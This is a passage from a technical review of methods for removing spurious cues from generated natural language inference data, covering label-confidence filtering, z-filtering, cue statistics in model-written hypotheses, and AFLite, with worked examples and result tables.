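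Wu and colleagues report that the rejected samples were generally ungrammatical or wrongly labelled, but the same ablation study suggests there may have been other reasons for rejection. The 5 million samples came from the generator after the training stage that discouraged cues. Before that stage, about 3.17 million of the generator's samples passed the filter. If these were also out of 5 million, which the paper does not state, the pass rate was 63%. The extra training may have made the labels less accurate, or the classifier may be more confident when the familiar cues are present.

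Guo and colleagues object that fine-tuning a generator takes a lot of computation and has to be repeated for each new dataset. Their method masks some of the words in an existing pair and has a pretrained model fill the gaps, without training it further. They produce several candidates for each masked pair and keep the one to which a BERT classifier, trained on the original data, assigns the intended label with the highest confidence. Debiasing MultiNLI took them about 30 hours on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

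Without the label check, accuracy fell from 79.12% to 74.87% on the matched part of MNLI-hard and from 68.96% to 56.96% on HANS. Training on unmodified MultiNLI gave 76.42% and 63.25%, so the new pairs lowered accuracy when their labels weren't checked. Wu and colleagues also found much lower accuracy without their label filter.

Choosing the best of several candidates keeps one even when all of them are bad, whereas a fixed threshold can reject them all. Guo and colleagues give an example of a rewritten pair wrongly labeled entailment, with the premise "They were cleaning the pace all right" and the hypothesis "They are pushing the car." A threshold of 0.95 would probably have rejected this pair.

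### Good and bad samples

The following pairs come from the samples Wu and colleagues print from their final datasets. All passed the label filter and the cue filter. The first three are from the SNLI generator and the rest are from the MultiNLI generator.

| Premise | Label | Hypothesis | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is out enjoying the winter weather and having fun with their children. | contradiction | Everyone is out enjoying the summer | Correct |
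| Many people walking through a city street. | neutral | There are a group of people in Times Square. | Correct, apart from the grammar |
| Hair stylist performing a haircut. | contradiction | A hailer is performing surgery | Defensible label, nonsensical subject |
| The long-sought, the elusive, the elusive Jane Finn! | contradiction | She is easily obtainable. | Correct, with no shared words |
| The young inhabitants are brought up knowing nothing else. | entailment | The young inhabitants have been brought up knowing of nothing. | Wrong: "nothing else" has become "nothing" |
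| Pulitzer Prizes are given to books, magazines, paintings, and sculpture. | contradiction | You won a prize when you eat blueberries at dinner. | Unrelated, so neutral at best |
| In 1782, after only a few years, the city decided to impose planning guidelines. | contradiction | It took a few decades for 17 year-olds. | Meaningless |

The SNLI samples are mostly sound, but the MultiNLI samples are noticeably worse, perhaps because their premises are longer and cover more subjects. Wu and colleagues call the quality "reasonably good" but do not report how often a person would agree with the labels.

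Some of the errors seem to result from the old shortcuts. Seven of the ten words in the hypothesis about the young inhabitants also occur in its premise, and high overlap is a cue for entailment. Another MultiNLI hypothesis, about violence among theatrical people, is gibberish that includes "hasn't", "don't" and "isn't". Its label is contradiction, and the classifier must have given that label a probability above 0.95. The negations are a likely reason, since negation is a cue for contradiction, but one sample cannot prove it.

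### How strict should the threshold be?

A high threshold removes wrong labels, but it also favours pairs the classifier is confident about. That classifier was trained on the corpus whose cues the new data should counteract.

A classifier that has learned a spurious cue can make the filter discard correct examples that go against the cue and keep less certain ones that match it. Ignoring the neutral label, suppose the relation between two sentences favours entailment over contradiction by 50 to 1. The classifier gives entailment a probability of 0.98, and the pair passes. Now suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody", and the classifier has learned to multiply the odds of contradiction by 9 for this word. The odds of entailment drop to 5.6 to 1 and its probability to 0.85, so the filter discards a correct entailment of the kind that SNLI lacks. In another pair, the sentences favour contradiction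 by only 3 to 1, which would give a probability of 0.75. If that hypothesis contains "nobody", the odds rise to 27 to 1 and the probability to 0.96, so the pair passes.

Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would keep the entailment but still admit the doubtful contradiction. The cue filter, which runs afterwards, can remove surplus contradictions that contain "nobody", but it cannot restore entailments that the label filter has discarded.

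Wu and colleagues report results only for a threshold of 0.95. The closest comparison of thresholds is an older one by Starc and Mladenić, who tested 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. They cut every filtered dataset to the size of the original, with equal numbers of each label, so that a stricter threshold did not also mean less data. They then trained a new classifier on each dataset. With their best generator, accuracy on the SNLI test set was 65.7% without filtering and 78.5% at a threshold of 0.6, compared with 81.2% when training on the original corpus.

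When the threshold was too high, accuracy fell again, which Starc and Mladenić attribute to examples that are "too trivial". For the premise "A man drives a red car", they consider "A man drives a car" more trivial than "A person is sitting in a red vehicle". Classifiers trained on strictly filtered datasets also scored higher on held-out examples from their own generated datasets, as one would expect if the remaining examples were easier.

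This result may not hold for a debiasing pipeline. Starc and Mladenić treated their filter as ground truth despite its 81.3% accuracy, and RoBERTa-large is a much stronger classifier. They also tested on ordinary SNLI items, where the cues still help predict the label. If a strict filter favours pairs with familiar cues, it should do more harm on SNLI-hard.

Later comparisons of filtering thresholds come from other tasks. *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) studies pseudo-labelling, in which a model labels new data for further training. On synthetic data, a confidence threshold of 0.8 did better than 0.5 or 0.9, although a second threshold, on uncertainty, changed at the same time. *WebSTAR* (2025) uses scores from a grading model to filter the steps taken by AI agents that operate a computer. It compares several cutoffs, with 100,000 steps each, and chooses 5, a middle score given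 to partially correct steps.

In speech recognition, *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label* (2022) reports that none of eight filtering thresholds reduced the error rate when the labelling model was large, although filtering had helped when it was small. A label filter may still be needed with a strong NLI classifier, because here GPT-2 supplies the labels and the classifier only checks them, whereas in the speech recognition work the strong model supplies the labels itself.

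Confidence may also be the wrong quantity to threshold. A probability of 0.95 does not guarantee that the classifier is right 95% of the time, and some classifiers tend to be more confident than others. For question answering, *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) replaced the confidence score with a vote. Six models, trained from different random starting points, answered each generated question, and the filter counted how many gave the intended answer. This worked substantially better than filtering by confidence. In NLI, though, six classifiers trained on the same corpus would probably share its cues, so a vote would do little to reduce the circularity.

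Some evidence suggests that filtering does not leave only easy examples. *PADMÉ* (2026) filters synthetic test data for models that evaluate AI agents. Human annotators agreed with the labels more often after each round of filtering, but their confidence, a rough measure of how easy the pairs were, rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2. However, a pair that is hard for a person can still be easy for a classifier that has learned a cue. The filter also discarded some good data. In a sample of 36 pairs rejected by its first stage, the annotators agreed with the label in 14.

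Other NLI pipelines try to offset the classifier's biases. *DISCO* (2022) has GPT-3 rewrite existing examples, removes rewrites with excessive overlap or with a negation word that serves as a shortcut, and then uses a classifier to check the labels. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) selects training examples on which the model is uncertain. To limit label errors, one variant keeps only those that the model still gets right. *WANLI* (2022) likewise keeps the generated pairs that are most ambiguous to a classifier, many of which a threshold of 0.95 would discard.

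None of these sweeps measures how an NLI label filter affects accuracy on items where the cues fail. Wu and colleagues' samples would be enough to test this. One could filter them at thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, cut the resulting sets to the same size, train a classifier on each, and compare the classifiers' accuracy on SNLI-hard.

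## What generated examples inherit when cues are not filtered

A label filter does not remove cues, and it may even favour the pairs that contain them. Whether a pipeline also needs a cue filter depends on whether the generator repeats the cues of the original corpus in the same proportions, exaggerates them, or dilutes them. Two papers from early 2025 report results that seem to conflict. Proebsting and Poliak found much stronger cues in pairs written by chat models than in SNLI. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found that unfiltered synthetic data mostly did not make a classifier rely more on word overlap, although they had expected it to.

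### Chat models with the crowd workers' instructions

Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions almost word for word, including the examples about two dogs in a field, to four language models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and PaLM 2. The main addition was a request for machine-readable output. Each model wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption, using a third of SNLI's training premises as captions. This produced 133,629 training pairs per model, or 44,543 per label. The comparison set from SNLI was the same size.

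Proebsting and Poliak first checked the labels by hand, reading 300 pairs from each dataset. They agreed with only 77% of PaLM 2's labels and dropped that dataset. They then trained BERT to predict the intended label from the hypothesis alone. The exact accuracies are in an earlier version of the work, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024).

| Author of the hypotheses | Labels judged correct | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Hypothesis-only BERT |
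|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 87% | 95% | 96% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 84% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 73% | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 70% | 91% | 90% | 86% |

For all three chat models, BERT predicted the intended label from the hypothesis alone about as often as the two researchers agreed with that label after reading both sentences. On SNLI, BERT was about 21 points behind the researchers. GPT-4's pairs have the strongest cues, but they also have the most accurate labels, so a filter that removes mislabeled pairs would keep nearly all of them. Wrong labels don't weaken the cues, because a hypothesis can sound like an entailment without following from its premise.

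Most of the label errors in the chat models' data are in the entailments, but this may depend on the subject. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write hypotheses for sentences from the abstracts of a mathematics journal. At least one of their mathematicians agreed with 74 of the 89 labels they checked. The neutral hypotheses were the least reliable, and GPT-4 later classified 41% of the neutral hypotheses in the sample as entailments.

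### The words that give the label away

For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", an SNLI worker wrote the contradiction "There are two women in the living room." GPT-4 wrote "Two women are swimming in a pool." The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Crowd workers used "sleeping" in the same way.

GPT-4 used "swimming" far more often than an SNLI sample of equal size uses any strong cue for contradiction. The word occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, 92% of them in contradictions, and "pool" occurs 14,638 times (91%). The most frequent strong cue for contradiction in the SNLI sample is "sleeping", which occurs 1,747 times (84%). The *z* for contradiction is about 160 for "swimming" and about 45 for "sleeping".

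The other labels have similar cues. GPT-4's entailments often contain general words such as "individuals", "outdoors" and "activity", and its neutral hypotheses add friends or enjoyment that the caption doesn't mention. Mistral often marked neutral hypotheses with "may" or "could", both of which have a share of 98%.

Some cues come from the examples in the prompt. The entailment example begins with "There", which occurs 16,707 times in Mistral's data, 99% of them in entailments. "The", "sitting" and "couch", from the contradiction example, are contradiction cues in Mistral's data, and "catch", from the neutral example, is a neutral cue in Llama's. Proebsting and Poliak also count Llama's "Someone" as a word from the prompt, although the example only contains "Some". Gururangan and colleagues suspected that these same examples had primed the crowd workers, and the prompt gives them to the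 chat model before every caption.

A classifier can exploit these cues with very few words. Proebsting and Poliak picked the most informative words with a chi-squared test, which compares how often a word occurs under each label with the frequency expected by chance. They gave only those words to a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence. With ten words, it was more than 60% accurate on each of the three generated datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

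### Old cues and new ones

Testing classifiers across datasets gives some indication of whether a model has repeated the crowd workers' cues or added its own, which a high hypothesis-only score alone doesn't show. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's data, which it wasn't trained on. GPT-4 therefore seems to amplify the crowd workers' cues by following their habits more consistently than they did. On the Llama and Mistral data, the same classifier scored 70% and 65%, well below the 91% and 86% of classifiers trained on those datasets. Many of the cues in these two datasets must be new, or at least weighted differently.

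SNLI may have been in GPT-4's training data, but verbatim copying is unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-4's hypotheses share few words with the SNLI hypotheses for the same captions. Their average Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sentences, is 0.20. A manual review of thousands of examples also found different content rather than paraphrases. Proebsting and Poliak had hoped to settle the question with models whose training data are public, but those models couldn't write accurate entailments.

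A simpler explanation for the concentration is that each generated dataset came from a single model. The habits of SNLI's many workers partly cancelled out, but here one model generated 44,543 contradictions, each without access to its earlier outputs. SNLI's FAQ discouraged workers from reusing sentences, but a model that processes each caption separately cannot check for reuse. The sampling settings also favoured more probable words. Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt, and another might produce weaker cues or just different ones.

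The generated data also contain gender stereotypes, as SNLI does. In GPT-4's hypotheses, the words most strongly associated with "woman" include "oven", "cookies" and "baking", and those for "man" include "mowing" and "suit". Some contradictions reverse the stereotype, pairing a premise about women with a hypothesis about suits or a business meeting. Balancing single words across labels would not remove these associations, because "oven" could be equally common under all three labels and still occur mostly with "woman".

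### A newer model with rules against cues

One remedy is to tell the model which cues to avoid. *SEA-NLI*, the 2026 dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, shows how well this works with a more recent model, GPT-5.2. In a pilot of 2,400 pairs, frequent words were again associated with particular labels. For example, neutral hypotheses tended to contain "might", "may", "perhaps" or "likely", much like those Mistral wrote for SNLI captions.

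The final prompt banned such words in neutral hypotheses. It also banned contradictions made only by adding "not", and absolute words such as "always" and "none" in neutral hypotheses and contradictions. Entailments could not repeat too much of the premise, and the hypotheses for one premise could differ in length by at most four words.

Examples generated under these rules still contained spurious cues. Before any filtering, predicting labels from word overlap alone, with high overlap for entailment, medium for contradiction and low for neutral, had an F1 score of 57, compared with about 33 for random guessing. Ranking hypotheses by length, with the longest as entailment and the shortest as neutral, scored 51. A four-word limit on the difference in length does not control its direction, so entailments can still be consistently a word or two longer. SNLI has the opposite pattern, so rules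 based on crowd workers' habits would not address this cue.

The researchers then filtered the pairs, keeping only those misclassified by both a logistic regression on the words and DeBERTa, a pretrained NLI model. Only 2.07% passed the first round, but the rejected pairs don't necessarily contain cues, because DeBERTa reads both sentences and may have been right for good reasons. The 2.07% figure is also doubtful. It is given as 492 out of 23,712, but the part of the dataset that passed the first round has 1,443 pairs. If 492 is the number of premises, each with three hypotheses, the pass rate is about 6%.

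Filtering did not weaken every cue. On the examples that passed on the first try, the overlap rule still scored 54, while the length rule fell to 39. On the harder examples, which GPT-5.2 had rewritten to get past the classifiers, the overlap rule fell to 40 but the length rule rose to 54. The researchers attribute that rise to an excess of entailments there.

The low hypothesis-only scores for *SEA-NLI*, between 21 and 29, are weaker evidence than they appear. They are not comparable with BERT's 86% to 96%, because BERT had trained on thousands of labelled hypotheses, whereas the two models tested on *SEA-NLI* only received a prompt. Without a premise, "neutral" is a sensible answer, and a model that always gives it scores 17 when the labels are balanced. When De Paiva and colleagues replaced the premises of 279 human-written pairs with an irrelevant theorem, four prompted models answered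 "neutral" at least 96% of the time. Such a test shows that these models don't guess from the hypothesis, but it doesn't show what a trained classifier could learn from it.

### A fine-tuned generator and the overlap cue

Zhang and Pavlick used MultiNLI and a generator closer to that of Wu and colleagues. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the corpus to write a premise and a hypothesis for a given label. They kept every output from which a program could extract the two sentences, about 1.82 million pairs. They did not check the pairs for correct labels or spurious cues.

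The cue they studied was full (100%) lexical overlap. The totals and percentages here are calculated from their counts.

| | MultiNLI | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 391,722 | 1,819,813 |
| Pairs with full overlap | 2,380 (0.61%) | 26,554 (1.46%) |
| Entailments among them | 2,139 (90%) | 24,360 (92%) |
| Neutral pairs among them | 69 | 690 |
| Contradictions among them | 172 | 1,504 |

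The generator made full overlap more than twice as common but only slightly more skewed toward entailment. The z-statistic depends on both frequency and skew. In a balanced dataset the size of MultiNLI, full overlap would have a *z* of about 59 for entailment at the original rates and about 91 at the generated ones, and nearly all of that increase comes from frequency. Whether this counts as amplification depends on whether frequency or skew is what matters for training.

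To find out whether the cue affects a classifier, Zhang and Pavlick prepared six versions of a Llama 2 7B classifier, each trained on a different share of MultiNLI, from none to all of it. They then trained each version further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs, either generated or taken from MultiNLI, with equal numbers of each label. They tested the resulting classifiers on MultiNLI's matched test set and on HANS.

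They predicted that accuracy would rise on MultiNLI and fall on HANS. This happened only for the classifier that started with 20,000 MultiNLI pairs. The one that started with the whole corpus also lost a fair amount on HANS, but its accuracy did not fall steadily as the generated data increased, and they consider that result inconclusive. In most settings, the original pairs helped more on HANS than the generated ones, or did less harm. On MultiNLI, a large enough generated set improved the weaker classifiers about as much as original data did.

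As a check, Zhang and Pavlick also used the generated pairs to build deliberately biased sets, in which every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. Training on these sets drove accuracy towards zero on the HANS items where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Because biased synthetic data can lower accuracy this much, they conclude that ordinary synthetic data must contain less of the bias than they had expected.

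The biased sets are very different from ordinary generated data, though. At the rates in the table, a random generated set of 73,080 pairs has about 940 entailments with full overlap and about 90 other pairs that contradict the rule. The same number of original pairs has about 400 such entailments and 45 contradicting pairs. The biased set of that size has 24,360 such entailments and no contradicting pairs. A bias between these extremes could do harm, but the experiment doesn't show at what level the harm would begin.

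### What this means for cue filtering

Both results could hold for the same dataset. A classifier might learn from GPT-4's data to associate "swimming" with contradiction and still do no worse on HANS, which doesn't test for such words. Proebsting and Poliak leave open how much the cues they found would harm a classifier that also sees the premise, and they cite Srikanth and Rudinger, who found that NLI models still use the premise in practice. Testing on SNLI-hard, as Wu and colleagues do in their ablation study, would give a better estimate of that harm than testing on HANS.

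The method of generation probably explains much of the difference in the data. Fine-tuning penalises a generator for departing from the proportions of its corpus. A generator that put "swimming" into a third of its contradictions, far more often than the corpus does, would have a higher loss, and training would correct it. A prompted chat model has one example per label and is not trained to match the corpus, so its most likely answer can dominate the data. But the two papers also measured different cues. Zhang and Pavlick did not report a hypothesis-only score, and Proebsting and Poliak did not measure overlap with the premise. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the 1.82 million Llama pairs would show whether fine-tuning keeps word cues near their original level.

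For prompted data, the case for a cue filter is strong even without proof that the cues harm a classifier. The cues are extreme, accurate labels don't reduce them, and the rules in the *SEA-NLI* prompt did not prevent them. But filtering would discard a lot of data. Fully balancing the single word "swimming" in GPT-4's data by deletion would remove about 14,000 of its 44,543 contradictions. Varying the prompt and its examples first should reduce how much of the output needs deleting.

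Leaving out the filter looks less risky with a fine-tuned generator, at least for overlap, but unfiltered samples mostly reproduce the proportions of the corpus, which a debiasing pipeline has to change. The generator does provide a large supply of examples to select from. Zhang and Pavlick's samples include 2,194 full-overlap pairs labelled neutral or contradiction, compared with 241 in MultiNLI. Keeping all 2,194 and only about 1,100 of the 24,360 entailments would reduce entailment's share of full-overlap pairs to one third.

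Nobody checked the labels of those 2,194 pairs, and some are probably entailments that the generator mislabelled. A label filter trained on MultiNLI might also reject many of the correctly labelled pairs.

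## Filtering out examples that carry cues, and how strictly to do it

To select among their generator's samples, Wu and colleagues use a cue filter that they call z-filtering, which runs after the label filter.

### The z-filtering algorithm

The input is a pool of labelled pairs, and the output is a set of accepted pairs and a set of rejected ones.

1. Start with an empty accepted set, or copy a seed dataset into it. Start with an empty rejected set.
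2. Take the next batch of pairs from the pool.
3. Compute the z-statistic of every feature for every label, using only the accepted set as it stands now.
4. For each label, list the 20 features with the highest *z*. These are the blocked features for that label.
5. Compare each pair in the batch with the list for its own label. If the pair has none of the blocked features, add it to the accepted set. If it has even one, add it to the rejected set.
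6. Return to step 2 until the pool is empty.

Because each list applies to a single label, the filter can reject contradictions that contain "nobody" while still accepting entailments that contain it. Those entailments lower the word's *z* for contradiction. Once enough other features have a higher *z*, "nobody" drops off the list and the filter accepts contradictions that contain it again.

The filter has no cut-off for *z*. It always blocks 20 features per label, so it keeps rejecting pairs even when the accepted set is nearly balanced. It never removes a pair it has already accepted. Without a seed dataset, it accepts the whole first batch, because an empty set has no cues to block.

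### An invented batch

The following example is invented. It tracks four words and blocks one word per label instead of 20. The accepted set has these counts:

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Highest *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2.83 (entailment) |
| friends | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.50 (neutral) |
| nobody | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.60 (contradiction) |
| sleeping | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.21 (contradiction) |

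The blocked words are therefore "outdoors" for entailment, "friends" for neutral and "nobody" for contradiction. The next batch has five pairs:

| Hypothesis | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is awake. | contradiction | Reject, because of "nobody" |
| Nobody is indoors. | entailment | Accept |
| The man is sleeping. | contradiction | Accept |
| A girl is sleeping. | contradiction | Accept |
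| The friends are outdoors. | neutral | Reject, because of "friends" |

After this batch, the *z* for contradiction has fallen to 2.14 for "nobody" and risen to 2.94 for "sleeping". The filter blocks "sleeping" instead of "nobody" in the next batch.

The result depends on both the batch size and the order of the pairs. If the filter recomputed *z* after every pair, "sleeping" would already rank above "nobody" once "Nobody is indoors" was in the set. The filter would then reject both sleeping pairs and accept only one pair out of five. With the same one-pair batches but "Nobody is indoors" moved to the front, the filter would accept three pairs, including "Nobody is awake".

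Wu and colleagues do not list a batch size among their settings. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *FinNLI*, used batches of 200 and also blocked 20 features. They applied z-filtering to pairs that Llama 3.1 70B had written about company reports, regulatory filings and earnings calls. They report that blocking more features or using smaller batches removed more pairs and left lower z-statistics, as the invented example would suggest, but they give no figures.

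### What the filter discards

Z-filtering keeps 127,000 of SNLI's 549,000 pairs, or 23%. It rejects about 85% of the pairs from the SNLI generator that pass the label filter. Wu and colleagues take this to confirm that the generator picks up the corpus's cues and relies on them, and they warn that adding its output unfiltered would strengthen the correlations. Measured by *z*, the correlations would strengthen just because the dataset is larger. Adding 3.17 million pairs with the same proportions as SNLI would multiply every *z* by about 2.6, though no word would predict its label any better.

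Gardner and colleagues called it "somewhat unsatisfying" to drop a whole example because of one feature. They worried that a filter might remove a word like "nobody" from the data almost entirely. A generator can write a new pair to replace a rejected one, which uses only more computing time. But if the filter rejects 85% of pairs, it needs about seven label-checked pairs for each one it keeps.

### Training the generator to avoid cues

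To waste fewer samples, Wu and colleagues put the generator through a second training stage. They first run z-filtering on the original corpus and keep both the accepted and the rejected pairs. They then continue training the generator, which has already had its label-consistency training, on the sum of two terms:

debiasing loss = likelihood loss on accepted pairs + α · masked loss on rejected pairs

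They set α to 1. The masked loss treats the tokens of a rejected pair differently depending on whether they form a cue:

masked loss = −Σ log [*m*ₜ *p*ₜ + (1 − *m*ₜ)(1 − *p*ₜ)]

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the generator assigns to token *t* given the preceding tokens. The mask *m*ₜ is 0 if the token belongs to a blocked feature for the pair's label and 1 otherwise. When the mask is 0, the term is −log(1 − *p*ₜ), which penalises the token. When the mask is 1, the term is −log *p*ₜ, the usual likelihood loss, so training still rewards the harmless tokens of a rejected pair.

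Suppose the filter has rejected the contradiction "Nobody is swimming" because of "nobody", and the generator gives the three words probabilities of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.10 (again invented). "Nobody" adds −log(1 − 0.30), or 0.36, to the loss, and training can reduce this only by making the word less likely at the start of a contradiction. "Is" adds −log 0.80, or 0.22, and "swimming" adds −log 0.10, or 2.30, and training reduces both by making the words more likely. The generator therefore still learns that "is" can follow "nobody", which it needs to write an entailment that begins "Nobody is".

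Without the mask, training would lower the probability of words in the rejected pairs while raising the probability of the same words in the accepted pairs. This conflict caused the ungrammatical text mentioned earlier.

The mask is precise only for cues made of words. When the filter rejects a pair because of length, overlap between premise and hypothesis, or the hypothesis-only classifier's prediction, no particular token is responsible, so the loss penalises the whole hypothesis. This probably happens often, because the classifier's predictions are by far the strongest cue in SNLI and many of the 422,000 rejected pairs must carry it. The mixed signals would then return for those pairs, which could be one reason why a smaller share of the generator's samples passed the label filter after the second stage.

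Even so, the cue filter accepted 40% of the label-checked samples from the retrained generator (808,000 of roughly 2.03 million), up from 15% before retraining. Assuming both generators wrote 5 million samples, the share that survived both filters rose from about 9.5% to 16%.

### What makes the filter strict

The number of blocked features has the most direct effect on how strict the filter is. When 20 features are blocked, they can gain no further pairs with their labels, while features ranked 21st or lower can keep gaining pairs until they enter the list. The strongest cues therefore end up almost equally strong. In the dataset that combines filtered SNLI with filtered samples, the five highest z-statistics lie between 17.4 and 17.5 for entailment, between 15.2 and 15.3 for neutral, and between 16.9 and 17.0 for contradiction. These levels result from the number of blocked features, the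 batch size and the pool of pairs, and were not set in advance. Blocking 40 features instead of 20 should lower them but cause more rejections.

Blocking 20 features may block far fewer separate cues, because several features can reflect the same cue. In SNLI, three of the five strongest features for entailment are versions of lexical overlap (above 0.8, above 0.9 and complete). In *FinNLI*, the ten strongest features before filtering were all cues for neutral, and seven of them came from the words "influence" and "factor". These seven were "influence", "influenced", "influenced by", "flu", "factor", "factors" and "actors". "Flu" and "actors" presumably appear because the program also counted strings inside longer words.

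The feature list also determines how much the filter can remove. On SNLI, the hypothesis-only classifier's prediction seems to account for most of the loss. The classifier is roughly 80% accurate, so it is wrong on about 110,000 pairs. For its predictions to be no better than chance in the accepted set, it must be right on no more than a third of that set. Even if the filter keeps all 110,000 pairs the classifier gets wrong, it can therefore keep at most 55,000 that the classifier gets right. This feature alone limits the accepted set to about 165,000 pairs, and the word, length and overlap features account for the rest of the reduction to 127,000.

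Magomere and colleagues left out the hypothesis-only classifier and added the number and density of financial terms in the hypothesis. Their highest *z* fell from 94.7, for "may" in neutral hypotheses, to 35.2, for overlap above 0.5 in entailments. Before filtering, "might" had a *z* of 56.8 for neutral. After filtering, their table lists it at 25.8 for contradiction, although their text still describes it as a neutral cue. The table could contain a slip, but z-filtering can produce this reversal. While the filter rejects neutral examples containing "might", it still accepts contradictions containing it, until the word becomes one of the strongest cues for contradiction.

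An existing NLI classifier was 3 to 5 points less accurate on the filtered financial pairs than on the unfiltered ones. Magomere and colleagues conclude that the filter had mainly removed pairs the classifier got right through shortcuts. This is plausible, but the removed pairs may also have had more reliable labels, because an entailment that stays close to its premise is easy to write correctly and the filter rejects such pairs for their overlap. No label filter preceded the cue filter, and experts later agreed with only about 77% of the labels produced by the final prompt.

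The filter's counts start from the seed dataset. The filter accepted about 808,000 of the SNLI generator's samples with no seed, about 801,000 with filtered SNLI as the seed, and only about 593,000 with all of SNLI as the seed. (The last two figures are the size of the combined dataset minus the seed.) In unfiltered SNLI, the hypothesis-only prediction starts with a *z* of 436 for neutral, and the next strongest neutral cue has 64. Even 593,000 new pairs are probably too few to remove that prediction from the list, so nearly every accepted neutral sample must be one for which the old hypothesis-only classifier predicts another label.

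### What a z-statistic of 17 still allows

On SNLI, the highest *z* fell from 422 to 17.5 for entailment, from 436 to 15.3 for neutral and from 434 to 17.0 for contradiction. Wu and colleagues describe this as a massive reduction, and for common features it is. But the label share that a given *z* allows depends on how often the feature occurs. At *z* = 17.4 the limits are:

| Occurrences of the feature | Highest possible share of one label |
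|---|---|
| about 150 | 100% |
| 500 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 42% |
| 100,000 | 36% |

Under the limit, a word that occurs about 150 times can still predict its label perfectly, and one that occurs 1,000 times can predict it correctly 59% of the time. In SNLI, 86% of examples containing "is sleeping" are labeled contradiction, but the limit for that label would allow a phrase this common at most about 46%. The old hypothesis-only classifier loses nearly all of its value. If it predicts contradiction for a third of the 928,000 pairs in the combined dataset, it is right on about 35% of those, down from about 80%.

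The remaining cues are therefore mostly rarer ones. The strongest features in the filtered data include "politician" for entailment, "championship" and "green suit" for neutral, and "york yankees" for contradiction. "York yankees" must occur at least 143 times to reach its *z* of 16.9. One such phrase affects very few pairs, but there may be many such phrases. A thousand phrases that each occur 150 times could reveal the labels of up to 150,000 hypotheses, or 16% of the dataset, without any phrase exceeding the limit.

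Filtering alone also does little to weaken a cue that has almost no counterexamples. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that 2,368 SNLI pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. If the filter kept all 13, a limit of 17 would still allow it to keep about 170 of the contradictions, and "nobody" would predict contradiction 93% of the time.

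Serrano and colleagues tried to balance the corpus without adding pairs, by giving each pair its own weight in training. An optimiser searched for weights that would make the three labels equally common for every word that occurred at least 100 times. For "nobody", complete balance would require each of the 13 pairs that aren't contradictions to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction. The weights made single words much less predictive of the label on SNLI and two other datasets, though the method failed on MultiNLI. But they made some two-word phrases more predictive. RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted data were still more accurate on test pairs whose words appeared with their usual label, though the gap narrowed somewhat.

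They offer two explanations. The few exceptions may be too similar to each other for a model to generalise from, however heavily they are weighted. Generated pairs could help by adding variety. The other explanation is that longer phrases still contain the information that the single words have lost, as Schwartz and Stanovsky had warned. This problem also applies to z-filtering. For example, short hypotheses could be evenly split between the labels, and so could hypotheses with "man", even if nearly all short hypotheses with "man" were entailments. Neither feature alone would have a high *z*.

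The hypothesis-only classifier is meant to catch such combinations, but Wu and colleagues trained it on the original corpus. The low *z* of its predictions in the filtered data shows that the old combinations no longer predict the label, but new ones may have replaced them. Training a new hypothesis-only classifier on the filtered data and measuring its accuracy would test for this, but Wu and colleagues do not report doing so. They also do not vary the number of blocked features, so it is unclear whether 20 is a good choice.

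### Filtering by how easy an example is to predict

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", needs no list of features. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of commonsense problems, as a version of an earlier method that used less compute because it didn't have to retrain a large model in every round. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) analysed it in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* and applied it to SNLI.

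Before AFLite filtered the data, RoBERTa-large was fine-tuned on a random tenth of it. That tenth was discarded, and the model converted each remaining pair into a vector that stays fixed throughout filtering. In each round, AFLite randomly splits the pairs many times, each time training a linear classifier on one part and predicting the labels of the other. A pair's predictability score is the share of its held-out predictions that are correct, so a pair classified correctly 45 times out of 50 scores 0.9. AFLite then removes the highest-scoring pairs, up to a fixed number per round, and repeats the process on the rest. It stops when too few pairs score above a threshold or the dataset reaches a target size.

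Repeating the rounds matters because removing some pairs changes which cues are strongest, which is also why z-filtering recomputes *z*. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable pairs in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining pairs, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

They also trained new hypothesis-only classifiers on the filtered data, a test that is missing for z-filtering. They compared vectors from three models. The oldest, ESIM, predates pretrained language models such as BERT. The accuracies below are for RoBERTa, trained and tested on each version of SNLI, and the last column gives human accuracy on the same version.

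| Vectors from | Training pairs | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 550,000 | 72.0% | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 138,000 | 53.6% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 109,000 | 49.5% | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 48.5% | 62.6% | 77.8% |

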